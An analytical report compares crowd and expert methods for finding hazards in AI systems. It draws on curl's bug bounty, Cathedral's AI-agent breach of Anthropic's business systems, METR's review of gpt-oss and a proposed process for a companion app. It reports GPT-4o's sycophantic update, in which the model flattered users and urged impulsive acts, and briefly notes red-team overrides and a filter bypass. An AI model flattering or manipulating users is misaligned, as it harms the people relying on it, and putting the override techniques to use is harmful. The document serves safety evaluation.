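The maintainers of curl started its bug bounty with HackerOne in April 2019 and ended it on 31 January 2026, as *The end of the curl bug-bounty* (2026) announced. By then it had uncovered about 87 confirmed vulnerabilities for just over $100,000, curl's founder Daniel Stenberg told The Stack, a technology news site. That is around $1,150 each, a reasonable price for flaws in widely used software. The maintainers could afford the rewards but no longer had time to check all the worthless reports.

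Stenberg tried several remedies first, according to LWN, a news site about free software. A form required people to declare whether they had used AI, but they stopped admitting it after three or four reports. He banned reporters, but they could open new accounts the next day. Public shaming worked somewhat better but didn't stop the reports. Since February 2026, curl has taken reports on GitHub without paying for them, according to TechRadar's *Curl will stop bug bounties program due to avalanche of AI slop*.

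An effective ban on AI would also have kept out useful reports. Stenberg knew of more than a hundred good AI-assisted reports that had led to corrections, according to *curl Removes Bug Bounties*. They were hard to find among the rest.

In a hypothetical example, the companion app's developer might receive 100 bounty reports a month, of which 20 are valid, and spend $40 of staff time checking each of the 100. That comes to $4,000 a month, or $200 per valid report before rewards. If AI tools then raise the total to 1,000 reports, of which 30 are valid, checking them all costs $40,000 a month, and each of the ten additional valid reports costs $3,600.

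If the developer can't afford that and has staff to review only 200 of the 1,000 reports a month, it will learn of fewer hazards than it did before submissions surged, even though the bounty now attracts more valid reports. Staff who pick 200 reports at random will find about six valid ones, compared with 20 before the surge.

Staff in this position will look for shortcuts, and might read only reports from people with a good record or only those with complete instructions for reproducing the problem. Either rule would exclude the school counsellor, who has no record and only two screenshots. *The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs* suggests using a language model to grade submissions, which would save a lot of reading. But the model could grade a complete, technical-looking AI-written report of a flaw that doesn't exist above a worried parent's few untidy sentences about a real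 one. A developer would need to check a random sample of the rejected reports to find out whether the model was discarding valid ones.

Stenberg says the security reports curl has received since about March 2026 have been of high quality, but there are so many that he calls the situation chaos. Ending the rewards may have discouraged people who were only after money. AI models also improved during those months, so it's hard to know how much the policy change improved the reports.

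Somebody still has to fix the flaws that good reports identify. *Security flaws in Anthropic tech 'exposed by ethical hackers'* (Matthews, 2026) describes dozens of flaws that the security firm Alt Security found in software built on the Model Context Protocol, a standard that Anthropic introduced to connect AI assistants to other systems. Developers had released fixes for the five flaws that the firm had made public, but not for many of the dozens that it had reported privately. Security researchers often wait for a fix before they publish, so this difference doesn't show that publicity speeds up repairs. The unfixed flaws do show that a count of reported flaws can grow for months while users remain exposed to most of them.

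### How far may a researcher go?

A bounty gives outsiders permission to probe a system, but the two sides may disagree about where that permission ends. Anthropic had such a dispute in October 2026 with Cathedral, a security startup founded a few months earlier by four former staff of the US Department of Government Efficiency. Abdullahi (2026) reports in *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems in 12 Hours, Report Says* that Cathedral's AI agents entered Anthropic's business systems in under 12 hours. They got in through software that Anthropic had bought from other companies.

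*Former DOGE Staffers' New Startup Claims It Hacked Anthropic* (Yildirim, 2026) reports that the startup Cathedral said its agents had found paths to Anthropic's meeting transcripts, salaries, job offers and internal messages. The same article reports that Anthropic confirmed access to a limited set of sales, personnel and IT systems, but said the researchers hadn't reached users' conversations, source code or model weights (the learned numbers that make up a model). Anthropic added that the researchers had first spent several days failing to break into its own software. An Anthropic spokesperson said that monitoring had flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and that the company cut off access the same day (Tangermann, 2026, *Elon Musk-Linked Startup Says Its AI Agents Hacked Anthropic in Just Hours*).

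The finding seems to have been sound. Alex Stamos, head of security at the AI company Cognition, reviewed Cathedral's draft report for the Washington Post and concluded that the researchers had found a significant problem, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *前DOGE成员创办的AI初创公司Cathedral称12小时内攻破Anthropic内部系统* (2026). He called the risk from connected outside software a common and difficult one, and thought Anthropic could have managed it better. Anthropic disabled the affected software until the suppliers confirmed that they had repaired it.

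The argument was mostly about Cathedral's conduct. Anthropic accused Cathedral of breaking the programme's rules by not disclosing all it had done, and of exaggerating what the findings meant for national security. Cathedral replied that it had kept its access to data to the absolute minimum. Chowdhary (2026), in *AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours*, noted that nobody had independently settled which account was right. Both companies had money at stake, since Cathedral sells security tools and Anthropic was weeks away from selling shares to the public.

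Suppliers' software is hard for any bug bounty to cover. A company can invite people to attack its own systems, but a supplier's product belongs to someone else and may hold other customers' data. If the rules exclude this software, good-faith researchers won't look for flaws that criminals can still exploit. OpenAI's safety bounty partly addresses the problem by requiring anyone who tests Model Context Protocol connections to follow the other company's terms of service.

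The amount of data a researcher may look at is just as important. One salary record is enough to prove that an outsider can read salaries. Reading a hundred would give a better idea of the scale, but it would invade the privacy of more employees. Someone who finds a way to open other people's conversations on the companion app could prove it by creating two accounts and reading one from the other, without seeing anything a 15-year-old had written. The developer can then use the access logs and the code to work out how many real users the flaw affects.

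## Do crowds and experts find different things in the same system?

Nobody seems to have published a study comparing the hazards an open crowd finds in an AI system with those a team finds in the same system using HAZOP, fault trees or STPA. Simon Mylius argues in *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* that STPA's loss scenarios could inform risk assessments better than unstructured analysis does, but nobody appears to have tested this claim by comparing STPA with a crowd. The available evidence comes from partial comparisons, other industries, and products whose problems became obvious only after release.

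Many people expect crowds and experts to find different problems. *Reality Check* says the public notices everyday failures that experts may not anticipate, while expert red-teamers are likely to find deep-seated vulnerabilities through sophisticated attacks.

A fair comparison of crowds and experts would vary only who takes part, but real exercises differ in many other ways. Among the 228 exercises and methods that Feffer and colleagues reviewed, time limits ranged from 30 minutes to two weeks, and participants ranged from crowdworkers to licensed professionals. They observe that two exercises can nominally test the same system for the same kind of harm but give participants almost entirely different instructions. If invited psychologists spend two weeks with the companion app and the public gets half an hour, the psychologists may find more hazards only because they had more time.

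The two groups also overlap. Kennedy and colleagues report that the NIST pilot was open to the public, but that the organisers specifically invited people including AI researchers, cybersecurity professionals, lawyers and software engineers to apply. Some of what looks like the public's work may therefore have been done by experts.

### Annotators and users in NIST's pilot

That pilot is still the closest thing to a comparison of crowds and experts on AI. NIST had expert annotators judge the conversations and also asked the people who had used the applications for their opinions. Scores go up to 10, and higher scores again mean greater risk.

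| Application | Red-teaming: annotators | Red-teaming: participants | Normal use: annotators | Normal use: participants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Travel planner | 3.52 | 2.24 | 3.06 | 1.67 |
| Television guide | 3.75 | 3.34 | 3.58 | 5.00 |
| Meal planner | 3.74 | 3.05 | 3.56 | 2.03 |

Annotators saw more risk than participants in five of the six pairs. The exception was normal use of the television guide. In that case, participants reported no spoilers, and for helpfulness, completeness and satisfaction they chose the midpoint of the answer scale, which NIST's scoring converts to 5 out of 10. They were judging whether the guide was useful to them, which an outsider can only guess from reading the conversation.

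These scores are weak evidence. For two of the applications, every answer from normal users falls exactly on a step of the answer scale, as would happen if only one person had replied. Annotators also chose "unable to determine" in 111 of 741 judgements on whether an application had broken its rules. The scores come from set tasks, so they don't measure hazards that NIST hadn't named.

### Browsers and baby products

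Software companies have much longer records of what outsiders find. *An Empirical Study of Vulnerability Rewards Programs* (Finifter, Akhawe and Wagner, 2013) examined three years of bug bounties for two web browsers.

| | Chrome | Firefox |
|---|---|---|
| Total rewards | About $580,000 | About $570,000 |
| Number of rewards | 501 | 190 |
| Average reward | About $1,160 | $3,000 |
| Share of patched flaws in security advisories that came from the bounty | 28% | 24% |

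Network Computing, a trade publication, quotes the researchers' estimate that Chrome's rewards averaged $485 a day and Firefox's $658, compared with about $500 a day for one developer on a browser security team. For roughly the price of one employee, each browser's maker learned of about a quarter of the flaws it later fixed and announced. These figures leave out the staff time spent reading reports, the work that later overwhelmed curl.

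Counting fixes can't show whether the staff would have found the same flaws anyway. Once a flaw found by one group is fixed, the other group can't find it in the current version, so the two groups' lists would hardly overlap even if they had the same skills and looked in the same places. A report's value therefore depends partly on how long the flaw would otherwise have stayed open. If the companion app's developer had a security audit planned for next week, an outsider who reports a leak today may have it fixed only a week sooner, while a flaw that no audit covers may be fixed years sooner because an outsider reported it.

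Finifter and colleagues also found that rewarded researchers in both programmes had most commonly received one reward. This is compatible with the agent contest, in which 50 people accounted for 88% of the successes, because a few people can collect most of the rewards while many others collect one each. A company that invites back only its best performers will lose those many others, which matters if each of them noticed something the regulars had overlooked.

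The best-controlled comparison concerns ideas for baby products. In *The Value of Crowdsourcing* (2012), Marion Poetz and Martin Schreier ran a contest for users to solve a problem that a company's professionals had worked on. Executives then rated all the ideas without knowing who had written them. The users' ideas scored significantly higher for novelty and customer benefit, and somewhat lower for feasibility. Of the 22 ideas that the executives considered highly novel, 16 came from users and six from professionals, according to a summary by Moulvi, also titled *The Value of Crowdsourcing* (2013).

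The executives worked for the same company as the professionals and had probably already heard some of their ideas, or similar ones. That would make the users' ideas seem more original than they were by the standards of the whole industry. For hazards, though, novelty to the company is arguably the right test, because a hazard counts as new if the developer didn't already know about it.

Validity is a bigger obstacle to applying the result. The company wanted products that didn't exist yet, whereas a developer who asks for hazards wants ones that its system has. The users' ideas were less feasible, but this mattered little to the company because feasibility was fairly high overall. If a crowd imagines impossible failures, someone has to spend time ruling them out. The subject also suited the users, who presumably knew a great deal about babies. Moulvi makes an exception for products that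 are too technical for their own users. The parent of a 15-year-old on the companion app knows the child well but knows almost nothing about the age check.

### Two searches of gpt-oss

OpenAI's gpt-oss models went through an expert review before their release in August 2025 and a public challenge afterwards, so they might seem to provide the missing comparison between experts and crowds on AI.

Because anyone can download gpt-oss and retrain it, OpenAI wanted to know how dangerous a malicious person could make it. Its staff planned to retrain the larger model, gpt-oss-120b, to do as much harm as possible in biology, chemistry and hacking, and then measure the result. They had already tried the method on an older model, o4-mini, and asked outside reviewers to criticise the method, including METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities.

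OpenAI required each recommendation in the review to concern catastrophic risk, to improve the tests or add new ones, and to be feasible for staff within 14 business days. METR didn't assess the model's overall abilities or consider whether OpenAI should release it. It made 17 recommendations: seven on how to draw out the model's full abilities, six on extra tests, one on a safeguard, and three requests for information. It marked six of the 17 as highly urgent.

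One of METR's urgent recommendations was to do further checks on ProtocolQA, a biology test in which a model has to spot errors in laboratory procedures. OpenAI's o3 model had already beaten the expert standard on the other three biology tests, so ProtocolQA seemed especially important in deciding whether a later model would count as a serious risk. An earlier version of the test turned out to have overestimated performance, so OpenAI fixed it and ran every model again.

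Another urgent recommendation was to separate the questions a model refuses from those it can't answer. Suppose a model gives no useful answer to 90 of 100 dangerous questions. If it tried all 90 and failed, it is probably fairly safe. If it refused 80 and tried and failed on only ten, someone who trains it to stop refusing may end up with a much more dangerous model. OpenAI published results for a version it had trained not to refuse.

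OpenAI counts nine of the 17 recommendations as adopted, while METR's table adds up to eight. The difference may come from an urgent request for clear criteria on when OpenAI classifies a model as highly capable of causing harm. METR considers that request only partly met. OpenAI replied that it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology and chemistry, but it didn't share them.

The public challenge could hardly have produced any of these 17 items. Its entrants worked on a smaller model, gpt-oss-20b, and the rules didn't let them retrain it. They were looking for bad behaviour in the model, while METR was looking for mistakes in OpenAI's tests and had an unpublished draft, a description of the training data and transcripts of earlier tests. Conversely, a METR employee who noticed gpt-oss treating a user's words as its own reasoning would probably have had to leave that out, because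 it wasn't relevant to the retraining method.

The two groups' findings on gpt-oss did not overlap because OpenAI had asked the groups to look at different things. This lack of overlap would make the capture-recapture estimate of the number of hazards infinite, but it is weak evidence of what experts and crowds can find.

The scope of a review can restrict experts as much as a contest's rules restrict the public. In its threat model, OpenAI assumed an attacker with limited resources. This left out cases such as METR's example of a biology start-up that retrains the model extensively and then releases its version for others to build on. METR had clearly thought of this, but OpenAI hadn't asked about it.

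METR also worked under a non-disclosure agreement and needed OpenAI's approval to publish. OpenAI asked it to remove a passage that compared a confidential draft with the published paper. METR did so, and says its conclusions stayed the same.

### What came out after release

*Everyday algorithm auditing* (2021) argues that formal audits often miss serious problems that users quickly detect once a system is in use, and that product teams that have audited thoroughly are still surprised by complaints. One reason is that auditors may lack the cultural background or experience to know where to look. *Understanding Practices, Challenges, and Opportunities for User-Engaged Algorithm Auditing in Industry Practice* (2022) adds that some harmful behaviour arises only in particular settings, or is recognised as harmful only there. It cites search engines, review sites and translation software as systems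 in which users found problems that expert auditors had missed.

These cases are real, but a list of problems that emerged after release understates what experts find. When an expert finds a hazard before release and the developer fixes it, we can't tell whether users would have missed it, and the developer may never disclose it. Examining one such case closely to see what the experts knew is more informative.

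OpenAI has published an unusually detailed account of a sycophantic update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT. It began releasing the update on 24 April 2025, when ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The updated model was sycophantic in the sense that it aimed to please. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger, urged them towards impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions.

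OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) traces the problem to training, in which several reward signals score the model's replies and high-scoring replies become more likely. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. People sometimes prefer replies that agree with them, and OpenAI believes that the new signal and other changes together weakened the main signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

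For example, suppose an honest reply scores 8 on the main signal and 4 on users' ratings, while a flattering reply scores 6 and 9.

| Weight on main signal | Weight on users' ratings | Honest reply | Flattering reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 7.6 | 6.3 |
| 0.6 | 0.4 | 6.4 | 7.2 |

Training favours honesty with the first set of weights and flattery with the second, although nobody has changed how either signal scores a reply. OpenAI says each change in the update had looked beneficial on its own.

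Before launch, the standard tests mostly looked good, and users in a small A/B test seemed to like the new version. The safety tests that could stop a launch focused on malicious users. No launch test tracked sycophancy, even though staff had been discussing it as a risk in GPT-4o for a while and OpenAI's researchers were already studying related problems such as emotional reliance.

OpenAI also had experienced model designers talk to the new version at length, in what staff call "vibe checks". Some of them said the model "felt" slightly off. Nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy, and some testers were more concerned about a change in tone and style. OpenAI had to weigh a few people's impressions against the update's good scores. It launched the update because users in the trial had responded well, a decision it now calls "the wrong call".

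The release finished on Friday 25 April. By Sunday, usage data, internal signals and user feedback had made the problem clear. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday.

The experts partly missed the hazard and were partly overruled. They noticed a symptom but didn't identify its cause, so their warning was easy to set aside. The decision might have gone differently if one of them had written "this model will encourage people to act on their anger" and given ten examples. The warfarin team in London lost the question of patients' understanding in a similar way.

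The case is also mixed evidence for crowdsourcing. The people in the A/B test were ordinary users doing ordinary things, and their approval was the reason for the launch. A larger trial would probably have made OpenAI even more confident, because people tend to enjoy sycophancy. The trial measured what users liked, and nobody asked them what might go wrong. The companion app's developer could make the same mistake by comparing a jealous character with an easygoing one and keeping whichever gets more thumbs-up ratings.

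A structured analysis might have helped. An STPA team would have drawn the ratings as feedback from users to the training process and asked what happens when that feedback is misleading, which is a standard STPA question. That could easily have led them to consider a user who approves of a reply that harms them. But *From Silos to Systems* points out that engineers have traditionally used STPA where people agree on what is unsafe, such as a plane crash. Here, some of OpenAI's testers seem to have seen the change as a matter of style. However, OpenAI's written rules for its models already discouraged sycophancy, so a team wouldn't have had to decide from scratch whether it was a problem.

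OpenAI said afterwards that behaviour problems could block a launch even when the scores looked good. That addresses the overruling, but does less to solve the original difficulty of turning vague unease into a named hazard.

Other companies' failures are harder to classify. When Cathedral's agents used third-party software to enter Anthropic's business systems in October 2026, security experts already knew that such software was a common risk. It isn't public whether anyone at Anthropic had warned about this particular software and been overruled.

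### What users can't see

ChatGPT's users could see that it was flattering them, but not that OpenAI had added a reward signal based on their ratings. Only someone with access to the training process could connect the two, and even OpenAI describes its explanation as an early assessment. Knowing the cause gives a developer more ways to fix the problem. Seeing the flattery is enough for a developer to instruct the model to stop, as OpenAI did on the Sunday night, but the developer has to know about the ratings to reduce their weight.

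In two earlier cases, outsiders also triggered a failure before insiders identified its cause. Contest participants got models to treat outside text as the models' own reasoning before researchers explained why this worked. At DEF CON in 2024, participants got past OLMo's filter before the judges found the weakness in its setup.

Outsiders can't detect some hazards just by using a model. If a model refuses to help with a dangerous experiment, the person asking can't tell whether it knows the answer without retraining it. Anyone with enough computing power could retrain gpt-oss after its release, but by then OpenAI couldn't take the model back.

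Gradual harm is different because the people affected can't tell whether the system caused it. Suppose the companion app's developer takes 10,000 users who already talk to jealous characters and removes the jealousy for a randomly chosen half. Three months later, 300 people in the unchanged half have stopped seeing their friends, compared with 200 in the other half. The jealousy then caused roughly 100 of the 300 cases. None of the 300 can know whether they are among those 100, because they can't see how they would have fared with a different character, so some will wrongly blame or defend the app.

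A school counsellor can't run that trial as the developer can, but may be the reason anyone thinks to count friendships. OpenAI's A/B test was also a controlled trial, and it failed because it measured approval.

Most of these findings depended on being given access as well as on skill. METR's staff could criticise OpenAI's retraining method because OpenAI had shown it to them, and equally skilled people without the draft could not have done so. Comparing experts with crowds therefore often means comparing people who have inside information with people who don't. Giving a dozen parents the companion app's complaint records might change what they find more than training them in HAZOP would.

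The cases below all come from AI systems. The record usually shows who found a problem first, but that doesn't prove nobody else could have found it.

| Type of hazard or flaw | Example | Who found it | What made that possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm that users enjoy | GPT-4o encourages anger and impulsive acts | OpenAI's testers sensed a problem, which became clear after release | Experience with earlier models, then large numbers of users |
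| Cause in training | Users' ratings reward agreement | OpenAI's staff | Access to the training process |
| Error in a safety test | ProtocolQA overestimates ability | OpenAI corrected it; METR had asked for more checks | Access to unpublished methods |
| New way to override instructions | A model takes a user's text for its own reasoning | Contest participants | Many attempts by skilled people |
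| Hidden weakness in the setup | OLMo's filter doesn't guarantee a refusal | The judges at DEF CON | Access to the setup |
| Cultural stereotype | A model matches prisoners' crimes to ethnic names | Participants in Singapore | Local knowledge |
| Failure in one language | A bank's staff chatbot names shares in Thai | Outside testers | Local knowledge |
| Harm to people or places outside the conversation | A hiking chatbot sends visitors to fragile areas | Researchers working through a list of stakeholders | Method |
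| Subtle effect on a user | A robot changes what a person associates with an activity | Five people using HAZOP guidewords | Method, and a mixed group |

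## How should AI labs and evaluators combine the two?

OpenAI had METR and the public look for different things in gpt-oss, so the results of one search could not be used to check the other. A developer can avoid this by planning the two searches together. Regulations and voluntary agreements already call for parts of both searches but include little about how to connect them.

### What the rules call for

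The most detailed requirements are in the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. Companies can voluntarily sign the code to comply with the EU's AI Act, which is binding. Its safety chapter covers systemic risks, roughly the large-scale risks specific to the most capable models. The European Commission says this chapter is relevant only to a small number of providers. The chapter's chairs had 5 to 15 in mind, according to their statement in the Future of Life Institute's online copy, *Safety & Security Chapter*. From 2 August 2026, the Commission can demand information or recall a model, according to the Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

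Before releasing a model, a signatory must use a structured process to identify its risks. The signatory lists risks based on the types in the code's appendix, taking into account past incidents and near misses, and then writes scenarios for those it considers systemic. This process is looser than HAZOP or STPA because the code doesn't prescribe the questions to ask. A company could use STPA to meet the requirement, but the measures on identifying and modelling risks don't mention it.

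The code is stricter about outside testing than about public input. Signatories must do some open-ended testing for unexpected behaviour. They must also give independent evaluators free access to the model, including a version with the fewest safeguards, unless the model is similar to one already known to be safe. The code suggests many ways to gather background information, including lay surveys, community consultations, web searches and expert panels. Bug bounties are one of its 11 examples of how to monitor a model after release. A company could apparently comply without consulting the public before launch.

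The White House accord is less specific. Six US companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, signed it on 29 September 2026 (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #83*). Duball describes it as self-regulation based on independent audits and internal controls (*White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). Each company agreed to form an internal safety team and hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026, and to have minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027 (The Jerusalem Post, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*). These dated commitments include no method of hazard analysis and no role for the public. No date has been set for the auditors to finish their work (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*).

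In September 2025, Mylius described companies' safety frameworks as consisting mostly of if-then commitments, in which the company adds a certain protection if a model reaches a certain capability. This concentrates effort on a few severe threats that somebody has already identified.

The US government was slow to define red-teaming in its guidance. A 2023 executive order, since revoked, mentioned it eight times and directed federal agencies to write guidelines. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* reports that when NIST asked for comments, even companies with red-teaming experience wanted more concrete guidance. NIST's own pilot, which used three kinds of test on the same applications, came closer to combining crowdsourcing with expert analysis.

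If the companion app's developer rents its language model from another company, neither the EU code's safety chapter nor the accord applies to the developer, so combining the two searches would be voluntary.

### A pilot that compares methods

In *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, Mylius proposes that a company with no structured method try STPA on one problem before deciding whether to adopt it. One or two people would choose a threat that already worries the company and interview the staff who know the system best. Someone who already works in system safety could learn the method in a few weeks. The analysts would list unsafe actions and loss scenarios, then compare them with the risks the company's current techniques had found. The company would record the cost of the pilot and judge it by the number of new loss scenarios and the severity of the losses.

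Starting small addresses the complaint that STPA takes too much work, and Mylius expects the company to be able to reuse much of the analysis for other threats. After an accident, investigators could also start from the control diagram when using CAST, a related method for finding out why something went wrong.

However, the proposed comparison is biased towards STPA. Suppose the company's current techniques have found 30 hazards and STPA finds 40, with 20 on both lists. The pilot's results would include the 20 new hazards, but not necessarily the ten that STPA missed, which matter if the company is considering replacing its current techniques. The interviews could also inflate the overlap, since the engineers who describe the system to the analysts may mention hazards from earlier workshops.

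Both problems are easy to reduce. The company can count what each method missed, and ask interviewees to explain how the system works without saying what worries them. It could also run a scenario survey on the same product during the same weeks. This would add a crowd to the comparison and produce the direct evidence that nobody seems to have published. The survey would cost a few thousand dollars, and the responses would take some time to read. The companion app would suit this better than Mylius's own example, an AI agent inside a company, because ordinary people know something about how the app is used.

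### Reports and legal protection

Members of the public will also find hazards without being asked to look. For *FLARE-AI*, Longpre and colleagues consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations and found that many AI researchers didn't know about existing reporting channels, including those of OpenAI and Anthropic. The forms they compared had 7 to 53 fields, and only three of the 12 channels allowed anonymous reports. People who report flaws want a short form, but developers want to know the model, its version and how the person reached it.

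Longpre's team built a form with six required fields and up to 30 in total. Early questions cover whether the flaw has already caused harm and whether somebody could exploit it, and the form then skips questions that don't apply. The person filing the report can send it to several developers, security agencies and databases at once. This is useful because a single flaw can affect many products, and the team found little evidence that developers pass reports on to competitors. If the companion chatbot's sulky replies come from how its rented model was trained, other apps that use the model may have the same problem. The team hasn't yet measured whether the form leads to more reports or faster repairs.

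The idea of sharing reports comes from computer security, where a researcher who finds a flaw usually tells the software's maker first and goes public after the maker has had time to fix it. *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* (2024) proposed a similar arrangement for machine-learning models. Majumdar and colleagues suggest coordination centres that tag each report, so that Meta, for example, could subscribe to all reports about its Llama 3.3 model.

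People are less likely to report a flaw if they might be sued or lose their account for finding it. A safe harbour is a promise not to punish researchers who test a system in good faith and follow agreed rules. Longpre and colleagues consider this protection essential, and Majumdar's team want it to cover red-teamers.

The EU code contains a version of this. Signatories may not retaliate against independent evaluators who meet certain conditions, such as not deliberately disrupting the service or spreading private data they come across. Signatories also can't delay publication for more than 30 business days, except in unusual cases. But these protections cover evaluators the company has given access to, so a school counsellor who tests a chatbot at home may not be protected.

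A company's promise can't override criminal law either. Longpre and colleagues warn that possessing child sexual abuse material may be illegal even if it is synthetic and kept only as evidence. Their form asks about such material at the start and directs people to the proper authorities instead of accepting it. The companion app's developer should do the same, since some of the app's users are minors and it has to filter sexual content.

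### Which search should come first?

The developer could start with the experts, start with the crowd, or have both search separately and merge the results.

Starting with experts makes most sense when testers' time is expensive or the tests could be dangerous. Experts who know how the companion app works can prepare test accounts and tell the public to hold long conversations instead of judging single replies. Some direction seems to help. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* describes testers with a broad task and little time who kept returning to one kind of harm because it was easy to produce. It also warns that very vague instructions can make an exercise less relevant to real use. But participants given direction may just extend the experts' list, as the young chatbot users seem to have done with the lists they received.

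Starting with the crowd works best before the design is settled. STPA starts by identifying losses, and the people who would suffer those losses are well placed to name them. The participants in Singapore did something similar when, before testing began, they chose which biases mattered in their countries.

The main drawback is the time experts would spend reading the submissions. In the invented scenario survey described earlier, 255 of the 300 stories involved nothing the app could do, and reading those at ten minutes each would take 42.5 hours. The experts might also begin to think in the public's categories, much as Siddique fears that engineers will adopt the categories in an AI draft.

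Separate searches avoid both kinds of influence and let the developer use the overlap to estimate how many hazards remain unfound, but they duplicate some work. In the earlier example, the experts found 40 hazards and the crowd found 60, including 12 that the experts also found. If the crowd had seen the experts' list first, it could have skipped those 12 and perhaps found 12 others in the same time. But seeing the list might also have stopped people from thinking of some of the 48 hazards that only the crowd found.

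For most products, separate searches seem the best choice. The developer can still get some of the benefit of the other two options by exchanging the lists afterwards and giving each group a short second round. The experts can look for causes of what the public noticed, and the public can say which hazards on the experts' list they have seen. Only the first-round lists should go into the estimate, because the second-round lists are not independent.

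### One process for the companion app

The process below is a proposal based on the evidence so far, and nobody has tested it as a whole. It assumes a developer with a small safety team and enough money to hire a few outsiders.

| Step | Who does it | Evidence that closes it |
|---|---|---|
| Describe the app and agree on definitions | Safety lead, with the product team | A diagram that includes parents, schools, outside suppliers and users with false birth dates |
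| Search separately | Five or six mixed experts using STPA; about 300 members of the public writing scenarios or using a test version | Two dated lists, completed before either group sees the other's |
| Merge the lists into one hazard log | Two people who took part in neither search | A match or a "new" label for every entry, with disagreements noted |
| Triage | Safety staff and an outside reader, such as a school counsellor | A decision and a reason for every report, and a second reader's check on a sample of rejections |
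| Trace causes | The expert team | A causal path that staff have reproduced or confirmed in the app's records |
| Measure frequency | Contest entrants, paid testers or an automated tester | A failure rate, with the number of conversations behind it |
| Fix the hazard and decide on release | The product team makes the fix; an executive outside that team makes the decision | A repeat test that meets a limit set in advance |
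| Watch for problems after release | Users, bounty researchers and safety staff | None, because this continues for as long as the app is available |

Suppose the public search brings in the father's story described earlier, about a chatbot whose sulking has cut his 15-year-old daughter off from her friends. The experts' list includes the age check that accepts false birth dates, but not the sulking. The people merging the lists log the sulking as a new hazard and link it to the age check. They record the daughter's isolation separately, as a harm that may already have occurred.

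Someone in triage could reject the report because staff tried ten conversations and saw no sulking. The outside reader is there partly to question such decisions. A counsellor who has heard the same story from two pupils would have good reason to keep the entry open, even without screenshots.

The experts then return to their control diagram and look for causes. They might find that the product team rewards characters for longer conversations, which the father couldn't have known. This cause suggests hazards he didn't report. A character that prolongs conversations by sulking about friends may also learn to complain when the user wants to sleep, or to hint at a secret it will reveal tomorrow. One public report can therefore lead to several new entries, which is probably the strongest reason to have experts trace causes instead of just fixing the reported behaviour.

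Testers can then treat the sulking as a set task, probably with an automated tester because that would be cheaper than a contest. Suppose the developer retunes the character and then sees no sulking in 300 test conversations that mention a friend. If the true rate were still 1%, the chance of 300 clean conversations would be:

0.99^300 ≈ 0.05

The test therefore gives reasonable confidence that the rate is below 1%, but not that it is much lower. If users mention a friend in 500,000 conversations a month, a rate of 1% would mean 5,000 sulky replies. With 3,000 clean conversations, the developer could be about equally confident that the rate is below 0.1%, or 500 replies a month. A clean test isn't enough on its own to close the entry, and even 3,000 conversations are informative only if they resemble real ones, for instance by including slang.

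A test like this also can't show whether users lose friends over several months. The developer needs a randomised trial for that, like the one described earlier, and may have to release the app to a limited number of adults while it waits for the result. Until the result is in, the log should list this slow harm as open, even if the sulking has stopped.

After release, a bounty can cover flaws that outsiders can demonstrate, such as a way to read another user's conversations. A report button inside the app would suit parents and users better. Most reports will match an entry already in the log and only change its count. The experts should revise their analysis if a report matches no entry or involves a person or system missing from their diagram. For example, a teacher may report that pupils are sharing one adult account. The diagram assumes one user per account, so the experts need to reconsider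 every safeguard that depends on knowing who is typing.

The EU code has a comparable rule for the largest companies. Signatories must review their safety frameworks at least every 12 months, and sooner if a serious incident or near miss suggests that a model's risks aren't acceptable. A year is a long time for a small app that changes every week, so its developer might also repeat the analysis whenever it adds a feature such as voice or pictures.

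### Danger, pay and cost

Some tests are too dangerous to open to the public. A contest to extract advice on biological weapons could spread that advice, and nobody should ask volunteers to produce sexual material involving children. But the public can name a hazard without testing it. A parent can report that strangers can publish sexual characters where minors will see them, and trained staff can investigate under legal advice. The developer can also limit who sees the details. Longpre and colleagues acknowledge that a central store of unfixed flaws would attract attackers, which is one reason their system doesn't keep the reports.

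Prizes for each success encourage people to repeat what worked, so for the open search the developer should probably pay people for their time and add a small bonus for unusual, valid findings. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* notes that none of its six cases had a crowd with open-ended instructions and generous resources, and suggests that such a crowd might explore more kinds of harm, though experts would need to assess the results.

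Participants may also need protection from the work. Spending several hours reading a chatbot's encouragement of self-harm could be distressing, especially for someone who has been in a similar crisis. The developer should tell people beforehand what they might see, pay them in full if they stop early, and have a qualified person available to talk to them. It shouldn't recruit minors to test a product that may harm them. Adults can use test accounts set to a child's age, and teachers and counsellors can contribute what they have learned from children.

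The whole process may be too expensive for a small company, but a reduced version needn't be. The survey for *Anticipating Impacts* cost about £1,750 in payments to 156 people, and one of Shebl's hospital teams used 42 hours of staff time in meetings. If reading and sorting each story takes ten minutes, 156 stories take another 26 hours. A developer could get two independent lists for roughly £1,750 and 68 hours of staff time, although merging them, tracing causes and making repairs would take more time and money. This is difficult to compare with current practice because none of the six exercises in *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* published its full costs.

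Companies can also object that such a thorough process would bury the most serious hazards under hundreds of minor ones. Mylius addresses this by starting with the losses that matter most and examining only the actions that could lead to them. This makes sense for the expert analysis, but in the public search it would exclude hazards that nobody yet knows are serious. The developer should therefore apply these priorities when triaging submissions, not in the invitation.

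### Does any of it change a decision?

A well-planned search is pointless if the developer ignores the results. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* argues that offering red-teaming as the answer to every risk "verges on security theater". All six exercises it examined found problematic behaviour, but no company withheld its model as a result, and it was often unclear whether the company had dealt with the problems.

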